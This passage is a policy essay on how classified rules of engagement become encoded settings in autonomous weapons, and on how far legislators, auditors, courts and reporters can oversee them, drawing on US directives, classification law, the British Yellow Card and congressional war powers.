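# Classified Rules of Engagement in Autonomous Weapons and the Limits of Outside Oversight

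## Rules of engagement as software settings, and who outside the military checks them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are military directives that set out when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. They work as orders and must always stay within the law of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in a statement on American policy. Applying them has mostly been the job of a person, such as a pilot, a sentry or a ship's captain. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator, so part of the rules must be written into its software before launch as encoded settings, the values and logical conditions that put ROE into effect. Examples include the minimum confidence with which the software must identify a tank and the boundary of the area where the weapon may attack. Armed forces generally keep these values secret, so legislators,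 auditors, judges and reporters have to oversee rules that they may be unable to read.

### Four kinds of rule behind one shot

ROE are easily confused with the law of war, which consists of treaties and custom that bind states and which anyone can look up. A Cambridge University Press textbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement*, points out that ROE are not part of that law and that the Geneva Conventions never mention them. A government may make its ROE much stricter than the law, for example to avoid embarrassing an ally, so a soldier can break them without breaking the law of war. The government may also loosen them again as far as the law allows. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", which his own department can largely rewrite.

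An execute order (EXORD) starts a military operation. In American practice, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it at the direction of the Secretary of Defense to carry out a decision by the President. It often contains or refers to the operation's ROE. Weapon safety rules deal with accidents. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as guidance on safety concerns "that present significant mishap risk". It lists the law of war, treaties, safety rules and ROE separately, and operators must comply with all of them.

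Several kinds of rule could govern an attack on an enemy gun at the edge of a town. The law of war forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold. The rules of engagement might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a school. The execute order might set the operation to start on a Tuesday, and a safety rule might keep the warhead unarmed until it is 300 metres from the launch crew. All of these could end up as neighbouring lines in one software file. Someone reading the file without context would see two distances and would need to know that only the 500-metre limit protects civilians.

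### The American standing rules

The United States keeps a permanent set of ROE for its forces, *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. Enclosures A to K contain the standing rules of engagement, and later enclosures contain separate rules on the use of force for duties such as guarding bases at home. A Navy training manual, *Purpose And Scope*, describes the aim of the standing rules as guidance on applying force "for mission accomplishment"; their other main subject is self-defence.

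According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, the standing rules are classified SECRET and the handbook cannot reproduce some of their important concepts. The same chapter can still include unclassified extracts because American officials classify each paragraph separately, while a document as a whole takes the marking of its most secret part.

The unclassified core sets out principles. Commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units. Force in self-defence requires a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, units may attack its members without waiting for either. Classified enclosures cover particular kinds of operation, such as those at sea or in the air. Commanders can also request or impose "supplemental measures", which add a permission or a restriction for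 one mission.

An outsider can therefore learn how American ROE work in general without learning what the rules are in any given operation. A human reader can make some use of the general principles, but software cannot apply them until someone supplies the particulars, which are mostly classified.

Secrecy also makes it harder for militaries to teach one another. In 2009 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) in Sanremo, Italy, published an unclassified international handbook on ROE, with a substantial contribution from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The handbook's preface opens with the US Naval War College, which teaches both classified and unclassified material and has students from many countries. Classes with such a mix of students need model rules that all of them may read.

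### How a written rule becomes a setting

The Sanremo handbook also shows that some written ROE are already close to software. It offers a menu of model rules, many with a blank for a place, a distance or a kind of target. If the planner enters a list of map coordinates that mark a boundary, a program can continuously check whether the weapon is inside it.

Other rules are harder to turn into software settings. The card that American ground troops carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq required positive identification before firing, and defined it as "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. A soldier judges that on the spot, but a classifier, the part of the software that sorts sensor images into types, produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score that counts as reasonable certainty. Nothing on the card helps with that choice. One engineer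 could defend 0.80 and another 0.99, and the two weapons would behave very differently. Hostile intent is even harder because no sensor measures it, so engineers have to substitute something measurable, such as speed and heading.

The Aegis combat system, which defends American and allied warships against aircraft and missiles, has relied on substitutes of this kind for decades. Its crews use if-then rules that the navy calls doctrine statements. If a radar track meets certain conditions, such as identity, speed, altitude or distance from the ship, the system takes a specified action, which can include firing without a further human command. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, described in *Army of None* (2018) how crews prepare these statements for different threats and how a ship's officers choose which to activate, with a person able to halt the firing. The form of a doctrine statement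 is therefore public, but the values that a particular ship loads on a particular day are not.

A second American example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. Early in the Iraq war the value was 30, and strikes above it needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and had received approval for all of them. The value also varied by operation and target. Peter Gersten, an American general in the later campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that it was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander.

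The number determined who had to approve a strike, though readers often mistook it for a quota of permissible deaths. A strike below it could still be unlawful, and one above it could still go ahead. The Pentagon appears to have dropped the number from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Staffs still estimate civilian deaths before planned strikes, but the thresholds for referring a decision upward now depend on the orders for each operation, most of which are secret. The public lost a crude but concrete indication of when a strike needed higher approval.

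### An invented configuration

Complete settings for a weapon in service are hard to find publicly, so the example below uses invented settings and values for an imaginary loitering munition. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

| Setting (all invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Target classes | Self-propelled howitzers and truck-mounted rocket launchers, nothing else |
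| Identification confidence | At least 0.95 |
| Permitted area | A rectangle of 12 by 8 kilometres, minus a 500-metre circle around each of two hospitals |
| Time window | 04:00 to 06:30 on one date |
| Ceiling on expected civilian harm | 0.5 expected deaths per attack |
| Loss of contact | After 30 seconds without a radio link, no new attack; the munition flies to a holding point and, after ten more minutes, disarms itself and lands in an empty field |

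The software permits an attack only if all of these conditions are met: the object belongs to a listed class, the score is at least 0.95, the place and time are within bounds, the estimate of civilian harm is at most 0.5, and the link is working.

The estimate of civilian harm is a sum. For each civilian that the sensors detect near the target, the software estimates a probability of death, and it adds the probabilities together:

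H = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Three people with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give H = 0.4, and the attack may proceed. Adding a fourth person at 0.2 raises H to 0.6, which is above the ceiling and blocks the attack. People the sensors cannot see, such as a family asleep in a cellar, add nothing to H. Under the old cut-off value, the decision passed to a more senior officer, but this munition rules out any attack above the ceiling unless its designers add a step that sends the decision back to a person.

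### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 text does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department had thought the original version banned such weapons, while outside advocacy groups seemed to think the department had a hidden stockpile of them.

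The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level depends on the case. The primer explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies the invented configuration, approves it and orders the launch may well have exercised all the judgment that the policy demands, so the content of the configuration matters a great deal.

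Some of the directive's other requirements match lines in the table. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or obtain further operator input. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must review the weapon, and testers must try it under realistic conditions. The directive sets no minimum confidence level or maximum level of civilian harm, leaving those numbers to the people who build and use each weapon.

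Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The invented munition would need review because it chooses which howitzer to attack, and under the directive, a type or model of vehicle is too general to count as a target that an operator has selected. Aegis appears to fall under an exemption for supervised systems that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack. "Semi-autonomous" weapons are also exempt, but the definition depends on the department's intent. It covers weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has chosen, so the same hardware could be exempt or not. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a critical gap here, which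 is that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside its earlier approval. That list does not name confidence thresholds, so lowering one from 0.95 to 0.90 might not require a review, and a prudent programme office would ask at the outset for approval of a whole range of values. Adding pickup trucks to the target classes would much more clearly require a new review. The rules for retesting are separate. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests after any change to the system's operating state, although the text leaves the department's chief operational tester to direct much of the extra testing.

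The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines to include collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent. Of these three, only the law of war is reliably public, so an outsider who learns that a strike killed four civilians cannot tell whether the department thinks the weapon failed or worked properly.

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also ordered its own classified annex. No revised directive had become public by early December. The department may have missed the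 deadline or finished the update without announcing it, and the 2023 version is the latest the public can read. Meanwhile, plans for the weapons have advanced. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a single headquarters for its scattered drone efforts to begin work by October 2027.

### The overseers and the five tests

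The senior review is internal, and even the working group that supports it admits only federal employees and active-duty service members. Anyone else who wants to examine encoded settings has to find another way.

Congress controls funding, and its defence committees can demand documents and testimony. It has also passed laws that require reports on autonomous weapons. A single member has less power, and Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, could only write to Hegseth about the rewriting of the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego asked more than half a dozen questions and requested answers within two weeks.

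The department's inspector general audits and investigates it from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office, a separate audit agency, works only for Congress. Judges consider the subject when an injured person sues or someone goes to court to get documents released. The ICRC talks to governments in confidence about their conduct in war, while diplomats at United Nations meetings in Geneva debate rules for autonomous weapons in general. Reporters work from leaks, released records and survivors' accounts.

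These overseers differ a good deal in what they can reach. Their scrutiny of encoded settings is meaningful to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. **Existence.** The overseer knows that the settings exist.
2. **Reading.** The overseer can read them.
3. **Effects.** The overseer can work out what they will do in practice.
4. **Use.** The overseer can confirm that they are the settings in the weapon.
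5. **Time.** The overseer can act while action still makes a difference.

Outsiders might not know that the hypothetical munition exists, in which case they could not request its configuration. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons, and DefenseScoop describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

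The table takes a minute to read and requires no technical training, so the obstacle to checking it is getting permission to see it. A real file would be longer and would need a guide to its variable names, but a patient lawyer could read it.

Working out the effects is much harder. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would mean that about 95 of every 100 attacks hit the right kind of vehicle only if the developers had calibrated the scores on traffic like the traffic in the permitted area. Suppose that at this threshold the software accepts 90% of real launchers and howitzers and wrongly accepts 1% of civilian trucks (these rates are also invented). In an area with 200 military vehicles and 800 civilian trucks, it would accept 180 military vehicles and 8 trucks, so about 4% of the accepted vehicles would be civilian. In an area with 10 military vehicles and 990 trucks, the same threshold would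 accept 9 military vehicles and about 10 trucks, so more than half would be civilian. The other conditions might still prevent some of those attacks. Without the test results and some knowledge of the area, an overseer can't learn much from the table about the danger to civilian truck drivers.

The table may also not match the settings loaded on the weapon. A crew can load a new file in the time it takes to brief a mission, which would leave a committee's printed copy out of date. Confirming a match would take something like a tamper-proof log, or a digital fingerprint of the file that an inspector could compare with the approved version. The directive calls for technologies that are "auditable by" relevant personnel, but it does not require that anyone outside the department be able to audit them.

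The time window in the example lasts two and a half hours. No legislature, court or auditor works at that speed, so an overseer who wants to prevent harm has to see either the settings before launch or the range of values crews may choose from. An overseer who gets the file a month later can still establish what went wrong and press for changes to the next one.

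## Why the settings are classified, and how strong the reasons are

In the United States, whether an outsider can read a configuration file depends mainly on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. It sets out who can classify information, on what grounds and for how long. The order was still in force in September 2026, when Lauren Harper urged Congress, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, to write such rules into statute instead of leaving them to the executive branch.

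### How a number becomes secret

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, the written power to declare something secret for the first time. The government must control the information, or have produced it or paid for its production. The information must belong to one of eight categories. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure.

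Nearly any encoded setting passes the category test, because the list includes "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. Classification therefore depends mostly on the damage test. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official who significantly doubts the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, although nobody can enforce that rule in court.

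Probably very few officials ever ask what harm disclosing the number 0.95 would do. Agencies write classification guides, which list kinds of information and the marking each kind gets. A guide for the imaginary munition might contain the line "identification thresholds: SECRET", and an engineer who types a threshold into a file would copy the marking across. Whoever wrote that line may have been thinking about thresholds in general, years before anyone chose 0.95. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of guides in use at more than 2,000 when Obama signed the order. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply an earlier decision to new material, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one.

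The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts, but only if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that the separate items do not show and whose disclosure would itself cause damage. For example, a manufacturer's brochure might give the munition's range, a public map might show the hospitals, and a local notice might list a road closure on a certain morning. Together, they could reveal where and when an attack will take place.

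Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule applies to the official's purpose. If a commander raised the munition's ceiling on expected civilian deaths from 0.5 to 5, the change would embarrass the department, but an official who honestly expected the enemy to exploit the new figure could still classify it. An outsider would have to prove a bad motive without seeing the document. People with authorised access may challenge a marking before an impartial panel, and the order protects them from retribution, but this procedure does not help anyone without access.

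Officials must also set a date or event for declassification that fits how long the information stays sensitive. If they cannot, the default is ten years, which they may extend to 25. Taken literally, this rule would allow the department to release a two-and-a-half-hour window soon after it closed, but the department may be unable to act that quickly. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on a Pentagon memo that blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction".

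### What an enemy could do with each setting

The argument for keeping settings from overseers is that an enemy who knows a setting can exploit it, that showing the setting to overseers makes the enemy more likely to learn it, and that the expected harm outweighs the gain in accountability. The first claim is much more plausible for some settings than for others.

The argument for classification is most plausible for the setting that controls what the munition does when it loses contact. An enemy who knew this setting could jam the radio link for 31 seconds to prevent any new attack, keep jamming for another ten minutes, and then collect the disarmed munition from a field.

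The permitted area is nearly as sensitive. A gun crew that knew the munition would not attack within 500 metres of either of two hospitals could park its howitzer 450 metres from one of them. Publishing the boundary would then endanger the patients it was meant to protect. The time window is just as useful to the enemy beforehand, since the crew need only keep the howitzer under cover until 06:30. After that, the information is nearly worthless unless the munitions come at the same hour every morning.

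Knowing the confidence threshold helps an enemy little unless it can also run the classifier. With a copy of the classifier, a crew could photograph its own launcher under increasing amounts of netting and stop when the score fell below the threshold, for example from 0.98 to 0.94. But an enemy who got the classifier from a captured munition might well find the threshold in the same memory. Keeping the threshold secret helps most when the enemy got the classifier elsewhere, for example because it is a commercial product. An enemy could probably infer the target classes from its wrecked vehicles after a few weeks.

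The ceiling on expected civilian harm seems less useful to an enemy, because it describes how much harm the attacker will tolerate, not how the weapon finds targets. Militaries reply that an enemy could still use this number to plan the use of human shields. If each person near a howitzer has a 0.2 probability of dying, an enemy who knew the ceiling could work out that keeping three people by every gun would push the expected harm above it.

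This reply has some merit, and software makes it stronger. Under the old American cut-off value, a senior officer might still approve a strike above it, so a crew with civilians around it could never be sure of safety. With the imaginary munition, a published ceiling would work as a guarantee. But an enemy willing to use human shields can bring ten people without knowing the ceiling. Secrecy protects against an enemy who wants to use as few shields as possible, or who would use them only if sure they worked. That is a reason to withhold the exact figure from the public, but a much weaker reason to hide that a ceiling exists.

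The rank of the officer who may raise the ceiling is even less useful to an enemy. An enemy might infer that changes take longer when only a general can approve them, but it is hard to see how a gun crew could use that. The same fact is valuable to the public, because it shows who is responsible. Readers who learned in 2003 that Donald Rumsfeld had to approve strikes above a certain estimate of civilian deaths knew that he was answerable for them.

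### Whether overseers make a leak more likely

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on the structure of government secrets, supports the second premise. A wider circle means more people who might leak, and more messages from which outsiders can glean something. The size of the effect depends on how many people know already. Suppose that each of n people has the same small, independent chance r of letting a setting reach the enemy while it still matters. The chance that the enemy learns it is

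q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 200 people know a setting and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it (both figures are invented), the chance that it gets out is about 1.98%. Showing it to ten more people raises that to about 2.08%, while publishing it raises it to 100%. The reasons against publishing a setting are therefore weak reasons against showing it to ten people with security clearances.

The formula understates the risk from overseers in one respect, because it assumes they are no more likely to leak than anyone else. Pozen points out that the risk depends on who knows a secret as well as how many people do. In his example of a CIA assassination plot, intelligence officers share training and strong norms of secrecy, while a few Justice Department lawyers would have a different duty and might try to stop the plan. Overseers may leak a secret because it looks unlawful, but their willingness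 to object is also the reason for having them.

The third premise compares the added risk, multiplied by the harm if the enemy learns the setting, with the value of scrutiny. The two sides have no common unit, but the comparison still comes out differently for different settings. Scrutiny of the lost-contact delay would do little for civilians, and a leak could lead to the loss of the whole fleet of munitions. Scrutiny of the ceiling and the rank that can change it is worth a great deal, and the tactical loss looks modest. The permitted area is difficult because the expected harm and the value of scrutiny are both large. Another problem is that the department whose conduct is in question usually estimates the harm.

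### The Yellow Card

British soldiers in Northern Ireland had to carry a Yellow Card with their standing instructions for opening fire, and parts of it became public during the conflict. On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, army gunfire killed thirteen civilians during a civil rights march in Londonderry (Bloody Sunday Inquiry, 2010). The *Widgery Report* (1972), from the first official inquiry into the killings, printed extracts from the card. The 2010 inquiry rejected much of that report's account, but the extracts and the arguments around them are still useful.

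Rule 13 let a soldier fire without warning at someone using a firearm against the security forces or people they were protecting, or at someone carrying a firearm whom the soldier had reason to think was about to use it "for offensive purposes". Widgery asked whether a soldier should hold fire because of bystanders, and how sure the soldier had to be that an object was a weapon. From the front, a camera with a telescopic lens can look like a sub-machine gun. An autonomous weapon's configuration file has a number for each question, a harm ceiling for bystanders and a confidence threshold for identification. The card had no such numbers, so printing it revealed less than printing a configuration file would.

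The card still revealed some limits. Its definition of a firearm included nail bombs but left out petrol bombs, so a soldier had to give a warning before shooting at a petrol bomber. Soldiers could fire only aimed shots, which ruled out warning shots. The official justification was that rioters would soon notice if shots regularly passed over their heads, and the guns would stop deterring them. On that reasoning, people could learn the rules by watching soldiers, even if the card were secret. Widgery also wrote that gunmen deliberately used civilians as cover, though Rule 13 did not address bystanders. If he was right, the tactic did not depend on a published limit.

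There is little public evidence on whether the IRA planned attacks around the card's wording, so this case can't show how much harm publication did. The benefit of publication is easier to document. In 1980, after soldiers had shot at teenagers in stolen cars and killed two people, an Irish government paper quoted the card's rule that soldiers must not fire on a vehicle "simply because it refused to stop" (National Archives of Ireland, 1980), so Irish officials could say which instruction the soldiers appeared to have broken. The MP Kevin McNamara later asked in Parliament whether the card also bound soldiers in civilian clothes (Hansard, 1984). The minister said it did, and that the armed forces had fired first in 24 of the 73 incidents of gunfire recorded for 1984.

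British governments were inconsistent about publishing their rules on the use of force. Hansard (1995) records the defence minister Nicholas Soames refusing to publish the current wording because it was part of the rules of engagement, 23 years after Widgery had printed extracts. In 2002 the government published the army's guidelines on plastic bullets in answer to another question from McNamara. *Plastic bullet guidlines forced into the open*, in the campaigning newspaper the Irish Democrat, reported that publication came within hours of a legal move to compel it.

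A known rule did not guarantee obedience either. The Irish government's assessment of Widgery, reproduced in the CAIN archive's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal*, found that soldiers had "demonstrably ignored" the card. The Morning Star's *Army 'terror' unit murdered unarmed Irish* reports that former members of a covert army unit later told the BBC they had believed the card did not apply to them. An overseer with a perfect copy of the card would have failed the test of use, because the unit was not following those rules.

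### Hidden rules and hidden secrets

In 1973, while people were arguing about the Yellow Card, British officials were secretly drafting a plan called Folklore for a military assault to regain control of Northern Ireland. The Irish Times' *Entitling British troops to shoot citizens envisaged* quotes a Ministry of Defence official who thought soldiers would need to be able to fire "without fear of legal penalty" in certain circumstances. Someone who knew about the card could at least ask for its current text, but hardly anyone outside government knew enough to ask about Folklore.

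Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets, which builds on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, fits this contrast. A secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do with it. It is shallow when ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what. Most secrets fall in between, and their depth depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. Pozen thinks governments can justify many shallow secrets but very few deep ones.

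Published rules about secrecy make secrets shallower, because people can learn from them what kinds of secrets to expect. During the Second World War, Americans could assume that their government had secret plans to bomb particular German cities, but they had no such warning that it was conducting radiation experiments on human subjects. Similarly, a citizen who reads Directive 3000.09 can guess that an autonomous weapon has a secret area in which it is permitted to operate. But that citizen might never imagine a file with a permitted number of expected deaths, and would certainly not know that someone had raised the number last month. A weapon can therefore have shallow secrets in its general design and deep ones in its particular settings. Special access programs can hide a whole weapon, even from most legislators.

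Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, and that scholars had paid too little attention to the problem. An overseer who knows that a harm ceiling exists has a reason to ask for it, but the department can still refuse.

Legal scholars also distinguish secret operations from secret law. Jonathan Manes's *Secret Law* (2018) proposes principles for reform, including that the government should not conceal the scope of its secret law. Woods's *The Transparency Tax* (2018) weighs the costs of openness and concludes that citizens can demand maximal transparency about what the law requires. Neither proposal would require a government to publish its upcoming targets.

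Encoded settings fit awkwardly into this scheme. They are formally orders, not law, and a time window for one morning plainly belongs to an operation. But if an armed force uses 0.95 in every mission as its reading of "reasonable certainty", the number works much like a legal interpretation, since it sets in advance how sure the force must be before it kills. Such a value is also the most useful one for an enemy to learn, because it stays the same across missions, and this makes reform harder. A government could ease the conflict by publishing the standard and saying who sets the value and how they test it, while keeping the value secret.

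### A box inside a box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former government lawyer, calls the wider problem a "double black box". In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she describes the outer box as the secrecy around national security. Even many people inside it can't see much of it, because under need-to-know rules they see only the secrets their own work requires. The inner box is machine-learning software that turns inputs into outputs in ways even its designers struggle to follow. Together, they make it harder for legislators, judges and the government's own lawyers to tell whether an operation is lawful and effective.

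Settings such as 0.95 are mostly in the outer box. The inner box contains whatever makes the classifier give one truck 0.96 and another 0.40, and declassifying the configuration would not reveal it. Deeks also warns that software can produce plausible explanations of its output that are made up. The host, Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people do this too. Deeks answered that Congress can at least bring in a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense.

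Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* proposes a framework statute, reports and notifications to Congress, and "radical transparency" from the executive about how it intends to use such systems. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Notification duties are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while a battlefield system may run continuously. Legislators and their staffs may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. General explanations to the public could be boilerplate, and Patel notes that Directive 3000.09, which Deeks cites as an example of transparency, does not define "appropriate" human judgment or specify who decides what it is. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, since they are pressing it to adopt their products.

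Patel proposes, among other things, publishing unclassified summaries of the inventories of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to keep. The White House rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, and according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, the replacement has no comparable framework. Patel's broader evidence does not depend on the memorandum. After Congress required declassification reviews of important opinions by the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government released redacted versions that showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked, which suggests that agencies can disclose more than they tend to volunteer.

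### What changes when a rule becomes code

Putting a rule into software strengthens parts of the argument for secrecy. An enemy might be able to use a confidence threshold of 0.95 in calculations, but can calculate almost nothing from "reasonable certainty." Software also applies the same value every time, while a soldier can depart from a rules-of-engagement card when something looks wrong, so an enemy who finds a gap in the software can use it repeatedly.

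Code can also change much faster than a card. The Irish Times' *'Yellow Card' revised six times between 1969 and 1972* reports that British instructions had Cabinet-level approval, and the six revisions took just over three years. A crew could revise a configuration six times in a morning. Military software development is also speeding up. Jon Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect in September. Rapid change weakens the case for long secrecy because each leaked value is less useful to an enemy, but it also reduces what overseers can learn from each disclosure.

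Contractors add a separate kind of secrecy, because a company may treat its classifier and training data as trade secrets. Deeks warns that companies could resist sharing them even with the government. Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide illegality or embarrassment, but that ban does not cover a company's commercial secrets, and declassifying a threshold would not reveal the software that produces the scores. The June 2026 memorandum requires the government to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a military AI system without official knowledge and approval. That should help the department know what it is using, but it gives nobody else a right to inspect the system.

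In one respect, though, code is easier to oversee than a commander, because a tester can rerun the same night a thousand times and change only the threshold, which is impossible with an officer's caution. In the earlier example of an area with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian trucks, a threshold of 0.95 accepted 9 military vehicles and about 10 trucks. Suppose that at 0.90 the software accepts 95% of the military vehicles and 3% of the trucks. Lowering the threshold would then add, on average, half a military vehicle and about 20 civilian trucks. An overseer could learn this without understanding how the classifier works internally. Testers could also examine Widgery's question about the camera by showing the software several thousand pictures of people holding cameras.

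The results of such tests depend on the images used, and an enemy will try to look different from those images. The tests also require access to the classifier, which is usually harder to get than a table of settings. The June memorandum ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days, at suitable classification levels and with publication "where appropriate". Publishing a method would let outside engineers look for weaknesses in it, even if every threshold and test result stayed secret.

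## What legislatures may demand and what they get

A legislature has more power over a defence ministry than any other outside overseer, because it writes the laws and approves the budget. In the United States, lawyers still disagree about whether that power extends to the rules of engagement. The dispute also affects secrecy, because if Congress has the power to write the rules, it has a strong claim to read them.

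### Who may write the rules

The US Constitution makes the President commander in chief, but gives Congress the power to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Executive-branch lawyers have tended to read the President's role broadly. In 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that Congress could not set terms for how the President controls "the conduct of operations during a war". A 2003 memo added that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of captured enemies than it could direct troop movements on a battlefield. The department later withdrew both memos, but Lulu Mansour, in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (2026), argues that their reasoning persists across the executive branch. If that reasoning is right, the President alone controls rules of engagement, because they govern the conduct of operations.

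Mansour, a lawyer and US Marine, reaches the opposite conclusion from the Constitution's text and early history. The Articles of Confederation had let Congress make rules for the forces and direct "their operations". The framers of the Constitution kept Congress's power to make rules but did not include the words about operations in either Congress's powers or the President's. Mansour infers that battlefield command may have moved to the President while general rules stayed with Congress. Early practice offers some support. Congress adopted a 190-page manual for the army in 1779, and in 1799 it required naval commanders to keep their own regulations consistent with a statute. In 1804, the Supreme Court made a naval captain pay damages for seizing a ship under presidential orders that went beyond what Congress had authorised.

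This evidence is uneven. Much of the 1779 manual concerns marching, firing drill and guard duty, which are not closely related to deciding whom to attack. The 1804 case is closer to modern rules of engagement, but, as Mansour acknowledges, it rested on a separate power to make rules about captures. Nobody recorded why the framers dropped the phrase about operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* concludes only that Congress "arguably" has ample authority to legislate on how the armed forces are used.

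Mansour would have Congress enact a version of the standing rules of engagement and let commanders write the rules for each mission. A statute might, for example, list the munitions allowed in a certain kind of operation and leave the choice among them to the executive. Harrison Gray Otis made a similar distinction in a 1797 House debate, when Albert Gallatin wanted to require the President to station certain government ships in the United States. Otis objected that Congress could decide whether the ships were for offence or defence, but not exactly where they should be.

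Dan Maurer, a law professor, doubts that the framers' intentions can settle the question. In a two-part article in the *Ohio State Law Journal* (2024 and 2025), Maurer proposes a "military-agency test" instead. Under this test, decisions within a commander's traditional discretion are presumed to belong to the President, while Congress may legislate on decisions that carry out legal duties.

Under this test, the President would fairly clearly have authority over the imaginary loitering munition's time window. Congress could presumably set the ceiling on expected civilian harm, because that ceiling implements the legal ban on excessive civilian harm. Authority over the permitted area would have to be split, since the rectangle is a tactical choice but the circles around the two hospitals cover places the law protects. The confidence threshold is the hardest case because it serves the duty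 to distinguish military targets from civilians, but a commander facing a heavy bombardment might want to lower it from 0.95 to 0.90 to miss fewer launchers, which looks like military judgment.

### From writing the rules to reading them

The Supreme Court tied the power to investigate to the power to legislate in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959). Congress may inquire into anything on which it could legislate or spend money, but not into matters that belong exclusively to another branch. The argument over whether Congress may write rules of engagement therefore also affects whether it may demand to see them.

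On the strictest executive view, the rules for a particular operation would be off limits to Congress. Even then, a congressional committee deciding whether to fund 500 more munitions could reasonably say it needs to know how they choose targets. On Mansour's view, Congress could ask for any general rule, because it could replace that rule by statute. Under Maurer's test, it would have a claim to the lines of a configuration file that carry out legal duties. But someone has to read the whole file to identify those lines, and if the department does this, it also decides what Congress sees.

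The executive's second argument is that the President controls access to national security information, no matter who writes the rules. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced that power primarily to the President's role as commander in chief. A government lawyer could therefore accept that Congress may regulate a subject and still insist that the President chooses which members of Congress read the secrets about it. Courts are reluctant to decide these disputes, so the two branches usually end up bargaining.

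Mansour admits that winning the constitutional argument might not achieve much. Presidents interpret the Constitution for themselves and may decline to enforce a statute they consider invalid, and Congress has often let them. Mansour also suggests that Congress could enact its rules in secret. Legislators would then see the rules, but the public would have a secret statute in place of a secret order, and voters could not judge how their representatives had voted on it.

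### Who in Congress may see a secret

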